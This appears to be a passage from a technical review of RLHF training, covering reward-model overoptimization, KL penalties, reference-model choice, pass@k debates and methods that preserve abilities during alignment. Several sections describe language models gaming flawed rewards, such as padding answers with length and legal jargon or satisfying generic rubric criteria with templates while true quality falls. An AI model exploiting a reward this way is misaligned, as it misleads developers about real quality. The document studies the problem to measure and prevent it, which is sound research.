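A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, which usually come from the SFT model or one close to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score length itself and so overrate answers that are far too long. A policy close to the SFT model rarely writes such answers, but when it does, they score well and training makes them more common.

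Simple noise in the reward is less harmful. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to have a true quality only 1 point above average. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues did observe a reversal, which they attribute mainly to reward models failing on unfamiliar answers.

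### The first systematic measurements

Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of them to train "proxy" reward models of various sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both reward models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

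They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to each prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

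The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the gain wears off. Here is the best-of-n formula with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 nat | 1 | +0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 nats | 2 | +1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 nats | 3 | +0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 nats | 4 | 0 |

True quality peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting value at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then checked it against new results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

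Best-of-n never changes the model's weights, so forgetting can't explain any of its decline. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, so forgetting could contribute to the decline there. But larger proxy reward models led to smaller declines at the same KL, even though the policy started from the same point, so reward quality must have mattered too.

A KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. With the same illustrative constants, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at about 400 nats. The fitted constants differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL than best-of-n, both while quality improved and while it declined.

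Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

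Methods without a separate reward model show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods.

### Better chat scores and worse arithmetic

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the KL coefficient β and measured abilities directly. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, with PPO, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences generated by GPT-4.

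Lowering β caused large drops in average performance across 11 benchmarks with the 13B reward model. The 70B reward model was more robust, and its best results came at a lower β. The lowest β gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but considerably lower GSM8K scores. Ivison and colleagues point out that GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a policy that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely will do better there.

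In the main runs, the policy scored 58.0 on GSM8K with the 70B reward model (β = 0.0325) and 53.0 with the 13B one (β = 0.05). The lower β means that the 70B run had weaker regularization. If that alone determined the loss of reasoning ability, the 70B run should have scored lower.

Ivison and colleagues didn't put the rewards on a common scale, which weakens this comparison. If one reward model's scores vary twice as much as another's, the same β restrains the policy half as strongly, so the 13B runs may have moved further from the reference model. A large reward model also didn't guarantee good arithmetic. When the researchers trained a 70B reward model on a wider mixture of data, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.7% to 31.6%, but its GSM8K score was only 51.5.

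### A true reward and a learned one on the same task

In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a task for which they had both a learned reward and a correct one. The model has to combine N numbers with arithmetic to reach a target K. To make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, it could write 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. They trained a small model with 124 million parameters on solved puzzles, then trained a reward model on its answers, which a program had labelled right or wrong.

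They first used both rewards to pick the best of several answers from the unchanged model. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right:

| Puzzles | Answers per puzzle | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar values of N and K | 5 | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Unfamiliar values | 5 | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Unfamiliar values | 20 | 12.7% | 26.9% |

The learned reward was nearly as good as the true reward on familiar puzzles. It fell further behind on unfamiliar puzzles as the number of answers to choose from grew, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong answer that the learned reward scored too highly.

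Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with PPO and no KL penalty. Accuracy kept rising on both kinds of puzzle with the true reward, but with the learned reward it rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. In one run, many of the policy's wrong answers received high rewards. One solution that came to 23 instead of 24 received a reward of 4.2, while a correct solution to another puzzle received 6.0.

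Zhang and colleagues didn't match the training settings exactly, but the learning rate was ten times higher with the true reward, which should have made that run more prone to damage. This supports the view that the learned reward caused the decline, and it fits the common practice of training without a KL penalty when a program can check the answers. When the researchers added a KL penalty to the runs with the learned reward, it was either so strong that the model stopped learning or too weak to prevent the decline.

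### When a KL limit can't help

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, where the reward is assumed to be reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that staying close isn't always enough. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the errors in the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a great deal of reward by giving a rare, hugely overrated answer slightly more often.

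Suppose one answer has a reward of t, other answers average zero, and the policy gives the overrated answer just often enough to raise its average reward by 10. The KL cost depends on how rare that answer was under the reference model:

| Reward of the answer (t) | How often the policy gives it | KL if the reference probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if it is exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
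| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the KL shrinks towards zero while the reward gain stays the same, so no KL limit rules the policy out. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, and its true quality is no better despite the much higher reward. The model has failed to improve, but that alone doesn't mean it has lost an ability.

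The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and has a heavy tail with a finite average under the reference model. To conclude that true quality stays at its old level, it must also assume that quality is light-tailed. It doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. The proof shows only that such policies exist, not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL.

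Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and reward error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes true quality as high as you like. They say that real reward errors probably aren't independent of quality. For example, an answer's excessive length may make it both overrated and worse. The falling gold scores in the earlier experiments also suggest that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice.

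To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, which is light-tailed. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. A model that gave the best text they found in 1% of its answers would increase its KL divergence by 13.35 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03. Extreme exploitation at low KL therefore looks unlikely for Starling, though other rewards may have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, can't produce this failure.

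### Tests on newer models

Quality has also risen and then fallen with newer models and newer kinds of reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric). Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks.

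On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak of 67.5%. Many criteria were generic, such as whether an answer was well organized, so a model could satisfy them on every prompt with the same template.

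*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even faster decline in a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning:

| Training step | KL | Training reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but a comparison on 320 questions also showed a decline. By the end of training, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

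These KL values are probably averages per token, because they look too small for so much damage. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.00725 nats over whole answers could lower accuracy on the same prompts by at most 6 points. If the figure is per token, it adds up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, enough to allow the observed loss. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the model barely moved, though it is still good evidence that a reward can be wrong from the start of training.

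How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows in proportion to

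√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed. Beyond a KL of roughly ln M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The predicted growth with M fitted their results closely, though for the smallest proxy a formula based on ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so it isn't clear that the same rule holds when training changes the weights.

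Fresh preference data also helps. Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the reward model between rounds would reduce overoptimization, but that each extra round would help less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work on repeated rounds of RLHF found these diminishing gains.

Gao and colleagues' finding that quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters has held up less well. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models to summarize posts, with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. At a KL that did no obvious harm to the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

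Çağatan and Akgün also found that a KL penalty helps more than the comparison with early stopping suggests. Runs with a well-chosen penalty stayed stable at learning rates where runs without it collapsed. The penalty grows as a policy drifts and pushes it back towards the reference model. The bonus for variety does not bring the policy back, because it grows as answers become less probable.

### Telling a flawed reward from forgetting

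A rising reward and a falling benchmark score aren't enough to identify the cause. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on chat answers, its translation got worse as the reward rose. The reward model scored chat answers, so it could have been accurate even as the model lost some of its ability to translate.

The experimenter needs an independent measure of the same kind of answers that the reward scores. If those answers get worse while their reward rises, the reward is at fault, even if the model has also forgotten other things. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias can't produce this pattern, since it would shift every score by the same amount and leave the trend unchanged. A judge whose errors change with the policy could still produce it, so they also looked at which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied.

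Changing only the reward gives stronger evidence. When Yang and colleagues dropped a random half of the criteria at each training step, the 8B model's score on the scientific benchmark fell by 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Its reward on the full rubric was about the same either way, so the smaller decline didn't come from learning less. The fixed rubric therefore caused some of the damage, but this test can't show what caused the rest.

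Best-of-n sampling can test the reward without any forgetting, because the reference model stays frozen. If quality falls as the reward is used to choose from more answers, the reward is flawed. Steady quality doesn't rule out a flaw that appears farther from the reference model, because even sampling 60,000 answers per prompt reaches a KL divergence of only about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

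For an ability outside the training prompts, such as arithmetic after chat training, an experimenter can use the reward model to score solutions from before and after training. Higher scores for the new, wrong solutions would suggest that the reward model rewards the same mistakes. Higher scores for the old, correct solutions would point to forgetting, because the model got worse at something the reward model still scores highly. Ivison and colleagues don't report this test for their GSM8K losses, but they have released their models, so other researchers could run it.

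## How tightly should training hold a model to its reference?

A tight limit makes the most sense when the reference model is already good and the reward is unreliable, because the limit preserves the reference model's faults along with its abilities. It is a poor way to protect abilities that the training prompts don't use. When OpenAI raised the KL coefficient to 100 times its usual value, its model still didn't regain all the reading comprehension it had lost. Many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards now leave out the KL penalty.

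### How the coefficient changes the best policy

The formula for the best policy appeared earlier without its derivation. For a single prompt, where r(y) is the reward for an answer y, it is

π*(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(y) = β × [ln π*(y) − ln reference(y) + ln Z]

If we put this into the RLHF objective, the reference terms cancel:

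expected reward − β × KL(policy || reference) = β × ln Z − β × KL(policy || π*)

The policy affects only the last term. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

Z drops out when we compare two answers. The best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose a desired answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 under the reference model, and the only alternative has a reward of 0. At β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and the desired answer's probability rises to 0.23. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 22,000. The table also covers desired answers that the reference model gives less often:

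| Probability under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.957 | over 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000007 | 0.022 | 0.998 |

In the first row, a model that was wrong 90% of the time would still be wrong 77% of the time after the best possible training at β = 1. The formula contains only the reward and the reference model's probabilities, so it applies to faults and abilities in the same way. It also preserves whatever the reward doesn't measure, because two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had in the reference model.

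The effect of β can also be abrupt. In the second row, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of the desired answer from under 1% to about 96%.

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that changed β by at most 2% per update to reach a chosen KL. Lambert reports that developers who still use a penalty have since gone back to a small, fixed β.

### The InstructGPT experiments

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether holding InstructGPT closer to its reference model could prevent its losses on public datasets. These scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. The HellaSwag score measures how often a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description, and the other scores measure overlap with correct answers or translations.

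| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

The SFT column shows a model that went through the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO started from one that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Even so, SFT probably caused some of the losses too. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08. Since the SFT model matched GPT-3 when the prompt had examples, much of its loss without them was probably due to answer format.

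Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty could fix the losses by training 1.3-billion-parameter models with coefficients up to 2.0, using the original GPT-3 as the reference. DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered, and high coefficients greatly reduced the reward on held-out prompts. Results were similar when the reference was the model PPO started from.

When the reward model in this experiment scores one answer 1 point higher than another, it predicts that labelers would prefer that answer about 73% of the time. In theory, training with the default β of 0.02 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e⁵⁰, while a β of 2 multiplies them by only 1.65.

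With a β of 2, the best policy would stay fairly close to GPT-3 on the training prompts. Reading comprehension most likely still suffered because the penalty applied only to those prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, so updates could still change how the model handled SQuAD and DROP. Training may also have stopped before reaching the best policy, since it began from a fine-tuned model that had already moved away from GPT-3.

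Ouyang and colleagues had more success with a second term in the objective, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text:

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

In the smallest model, a γ of 20 or more recovered the lost scores, and 27.8 worked well at every size. The reward fell as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. The extra text doubled the training time.

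Ouyang and colleagues report that the models still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation, though the largest caught up on SQuAD when the prompt included examples. When they trained the smallest model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

The KL penalty was still useful when training included pretraining text. In another set of runs with that text, human ratings were best at a KL coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 or 2. Yet even a penalty 100 times heavier than the best-rated one didn't fully protect reading comprehension.

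### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. The paper's reason is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction isn't necessary. But how far a model moves doesn't show whether all of the movement is useful.

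DAPO's results don't settle how tightly training should hold a model to its reference. Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when trained with DAPO, compared with 30% when trained with ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes the gain to five other changes and doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. It tests the model only on mathematics, so it can't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

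*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with β = 0 does not refer to the base model, so catastrophic forgetting can occur. In the experiments described earlier, however, GRPO usually caused little forgetting even without a penalty.

In theory, a light penalty should barely reduce accuracy when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model is right 25% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 is right 99.99% of the time. The penalty also preserves variety among correct solutions, because they all earn the same reward.

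In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a small model. They pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions, two in code and one in ordinary language, each with a recognizable format. They then trained the model with PPO on grade-school arithmetic problems and tracked which formats it used.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model switched almost entirely to one code format during its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy on a single try rose, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell slightly towards the end of training. Removing the penalty gave similar performance. With a coefficient of 0.01, single-try accuracy was about the same, the 64-try score stayed stable, and the model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language.

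The format that takes over isn't always the best one. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one code dataset in pretraining, PPO converged on that dataset's format, even though solutions in the other code format had been more accurate before PPO, and this lowered the final accuracy. A tighter limit should in theory have kept more of the better format, but if PPO had converged on that format, the limit would have slowed the model's improvement.

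### Resetting the reference model

Developers can also keep the penalty but loosen it by resetting the reference, as in the multi-round RLHF recipes described earlier. ProRL (2025), a recipe for long runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

In the first example above, one round at β = 1 raises the desired answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.23. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, the second round raises it to 0.45 and the third to 0.69. After ten rounds it exceeds 0.999, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. In general, i rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/i, as long as each round reaches its own optimum.

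*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether resetting the reference only has the effect of lowering β. In one set of RLHF runs, the researchers lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i but kept the original reference. This worked better than a fixed coefficient but not as well as resets. They attribute this to resets keeping the policy near the answers that the reward model scored accurately in the previous round, which a falling coefficient doesn't do.

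Resetting the reference between rounds may help the model learn from an imperfect reward, but it protects old abilities less than keeping the original reference does. If the model loses some arithmetic skill in the first round, the penalty in the second round keeps it close to a model that has already lost that skill.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

How much a tight limit reduces the gains from training depends partly on what the reference model can already do. If the reference already produces correct solutions some of the time, training only has to make them more common, but the model must move much further to learn solutions that the reference almost never produces.

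Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training with verifiable rewards does only the first. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning without SFT first.

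The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one in 128 tries. On a competition test, one trained model was nearly 30% ahead on a single try but fell behind with more tries.

A model given many tries may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

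They conclude that the training concentrates probability on some solutions the base model could already produce and loses others. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Two later papers agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-try score by 2.1 points, but that the base model did better with 64 tries. The test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, although the paper calls the result decisive. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from the models' internal states that training changes the final distribution over outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors.

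*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the claim that training adds no new abilities. Throughout training, the researchers retested a model on problems it had failed to solve in 256 tries. A noticeable share became solvable, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems.

Part of that gain could be chance. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time, so on a retest it would solve about 23% of such problems with no further training. In another of the paper's experiments, which avoids this difficulty, the researchers trained only on problems that the model had solved in none of eight tries, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and the declines grew as the problems became easier. This suggests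 that the choice of problems affects whether training extends a model's range or narrows it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by making their parts more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million tries, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 tries. If training gets the model to do each of those same steps correctly 90% of the time, it would solve the problem in about 12% of tries.

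On this account, the two sides may be describing the same process at different levels. If each step is a choice between one right and one wrong continuation, the trained model in this example is about 7.4 nats from the reference model over the whole solution, so a tighter limit than that could rule it out.

Reviews of this research say the outcome depends on the starting model. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training mostly makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says the outcome also depends on how long training lasts. It cites ProRL, which found that the model made lasting gains in what it could solve on some hard coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but stopped improving on others.

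### When the reference lacks the desired behaviour

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines what happens when the reference model rarely behaves as developers want. Its main case is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model tends to keep the larger model's common behaviours and lose the rare ones. Developers often then use this small model as the reference for alignment training.

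If the reference gives a desired answer once in a million tries, the policy will rarely produce it at first, so the reward can rarely reinforce it. The penalty also works against making the answer common. Raising its probability from one in a million to near certainty adds a penalty of about 13.8β. At β = 0.1 that is 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1 in the earlier example, so the best policy there gives the answer only 2% of the time.

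DPO has a related problem, because its loss depends on how much the model has improved on the reference. Suppose the reference prefers a bad answer to a good one by 500 to 1. At β = 1, once training has cut this to 5 to 1, the push towards the good answer has fallen to 1% of its maximum, although the model still usually prefers the bad one. At β = 0.1, the push at the same point is still 39%, so training can continue. The problem is therefore most serious when β is high or the good answer is extremely rare.

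Cha and Cho first tested this in a simulation that represented behaviours as peaks in a distribution. One reference had six of the eight true peaks, and a distilled version had three or four. Training from the distilled reference consistently gave worse results. They report the same pattern in SmolLM2, a family of small language models, where models distilled before alignment earned much lower rewards than models aligned before distillation. Aligning first also means aligning the larger model, which may learn more easily for other reasons.

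Lowering β removes only the second obstacle. SFT on examples of the desired behaviour can remove both, because it makes the behaviour more common before reinforcement learning begins. But if SFT damages other abilities, a penalty for moving away from the SFT model preserves that damage too.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually still limit how far the model moves from the sampling policy, the version of the model that generated the current batch of training answers. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping. They divide each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the sampling policy, and stop rewarding further increases once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2.

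*DAPO* shows that an upper limit of 1.2 times a token's old probability restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit does not restrain it. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28 times the old probability to give rare tokens more room, and the model's answers stay more varied.

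The limit slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it near its starting point, because the sampling policy moves with the model. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by a factor of 1.2 each round reaches 0.95 after 25 rounds.

In 2026, Lambert described this kind of limit as the main focus of work on regularization for models that use tools. He reports that the developers of GLM-5 dropped the KL penalty to speed up improvement. He also helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. He reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe doesn't use one.

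Long tasks make drift from the sampling policy harder to control. A task may take an agent more than 20 turns, and the model can change before the agent finishes. The software that generates answers can also calculate slightly different probabilities than the software that trains the model. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks ran past 10 turns, but not when they took fewer than five.

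DPPO, a newer method that Lambert describes, measures this drift by estimating the change in a token's probability instead of using the ratio. Ordinary clipping would stop a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, because the ratio is 2, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. It would allow a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, where the ratio is 0.89, although that change is 1,000 times as large. DPPO ignores updates from tokens where the estimated change is too big.

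*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) instead uses a penalty whose strength depends on how far an answer's score is above or below average. This penalty outperformed a plain KL penalty towards the sampling policy in all six of the paper's experiments.

These methods make training more stable, which can prevent the sudden collapse of a model's abilities but not their gradual loss.

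## What else preserves abilities during alignment?

Developers can also preserve abilities by controlling which changes training makes. They can replay old training text, average the weights from before and after alignment, remove the part of each update that conflicts with old abilities, use a copy of the model to set the training targets, or drop the preference pairs that do the most damage. Each method has preserved abilities in published tests, but usually weakened alignment or required more computation. Most of the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

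### Replaying old text

Replay mixes earlier training data into the new training, as OpenAI did with pretraining text for InstructGPT. Other developers often can't do this, because companies that release a model's weights rarely release its training data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* substitutes OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The model trains on the new task and on predicting the next token of this web text, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to the new prompts close to those of the original model.

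The researchers fine-tuned Qwen chat models on narrow tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, using LoRA to train weights amounting to less than 0.5% of the model's size. Ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged general abilities, even with small datasets and few training steps. Replay and the penalty together almost eliminated the damage, and the paper reports that this did not hinder learning.

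Adding one passage of web text per training example doubles the computation. The KL penalty needs an extra pass through the original model, which adds about 50% to the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty takes much less memory with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so no second model is needed.

Lin and colleagues tested replay with real pretraining text, which they could do because OpenLLaMA's training data is public. Replay preserved reading comprehension better than averaging the weights did, but preserved common sense and translation less well. Their largest replay set, about 400 million tokens, covered only 0.03% of the pretraining data. They suggest the replay set contained too little text relevant to some abilities.

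### Averaging weights from before and after

Weight averaging happens after preference training has finished. Each weight in the final model is

(1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

Model averaging combines the model's weights from before and after alignment training, in a proportion set by α. If α is 0.5, a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.70 becomes 0.60. The developer can try several values of α without training again. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, model averaging had the best overall trade-off between alignment and preserved abilities, ahead of alternatives such as stopping early and LoRA. It was also much more effective than raising the KL coefficient in PPO.

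The curvature formula suggests one reason averaging helps. Damage grows with the square of the change, so keeping half the change leaves a quarter of the damage and, if the reward grows in proportion to the change, half the gain. But the same reasoning applies to stopping early, so it doesn't explain why averaging usually did better than the other methods.

Lin and colleagues think averaging helps because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and the average can use both sets. By their formula, the benefit is largest when the tasks are similar and the features differ. The quantity that determines accuracy rises by a factor of 1.41 if the two models share no features, by 1.15 if they share half, and not at all if they share every feature. The theory describes a simplified classifier, so it is only a rough guide to language models.

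A model's early layers represent words in ways that both chat and translation need, and averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Averaging other layers gave quite different trade-offs. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the network into groups of layers, each with its own α, and searched for the combination with the highest reward for a given overall loss of ability. They report that this consistently improved the trade-off, including for models trained with PPO and DPO and for Mistral-7B.

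### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, change the direction of each training step. They choose small sets of examples that represent abilities worth keeping, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. For each set they calculate the gradient of the model's loss. They then subtract from the safety gradient any part that lies along these reference gradients:

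projected gradient = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

Here g is the safety gradient, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the two reference gradients.

Suppose a model has two weights and one reference loss. Raising the first weight increases the reference loss at a rate of 1, while the second weight doesn't affect it. The safety loss falls at a rate of 1 as the first weight rises and 2 as the second rises. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training raises the weights by 0.1 and 0.2. The safety loss falls by about 0.5, but the reference loss rises by 0.1. Projection cancels the change to the first weight, so the safety loss falls by only 0.4 and the reference loss stays the same.

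The subtraction also removes any overlap that would have lowered the reference loss, so it can discard useful changes. It considers only the slope of the reference loss, so curvature can still cause damage over many steps. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the reference gradients during training, every five steps for DPO. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% before training and 1.57% after ordinary DPO. Calculating the reference gradients only once gave no protection, with a score of 1.50%, but refreshing them every five steps gave 3.35%. The curvature formula could explain why refreshing helped, because the slope may be close to zero at first and grow as the model moves.

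Sun and colleagues trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO, and compared projection with other remedies. StrongReject measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, and higher scores are safer. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B StrongReject | Qwen2.5-7B IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B MMLU |
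|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.83 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 56.59 | 67.28 | 71.07 |
| Ordinary training | 95.53 | 51.94 | 72.14 | 99.87 | 43.25 | 69.00 |
| Weight averaging | 73.44 | 60.44 | 72.93 | 83.29 | 62.11 | 70.21 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 29.39 | 64.79 | 99.93 | 16.82 | 61.21 |
| Added general data | 73.16 | 56.93 | 70.86 | 75.73 | 59.15 | 66.71 |
| Gradient projection | 97.14 | 63.96 | 70.64 | 94.48 | 57.67 | 70.00 |

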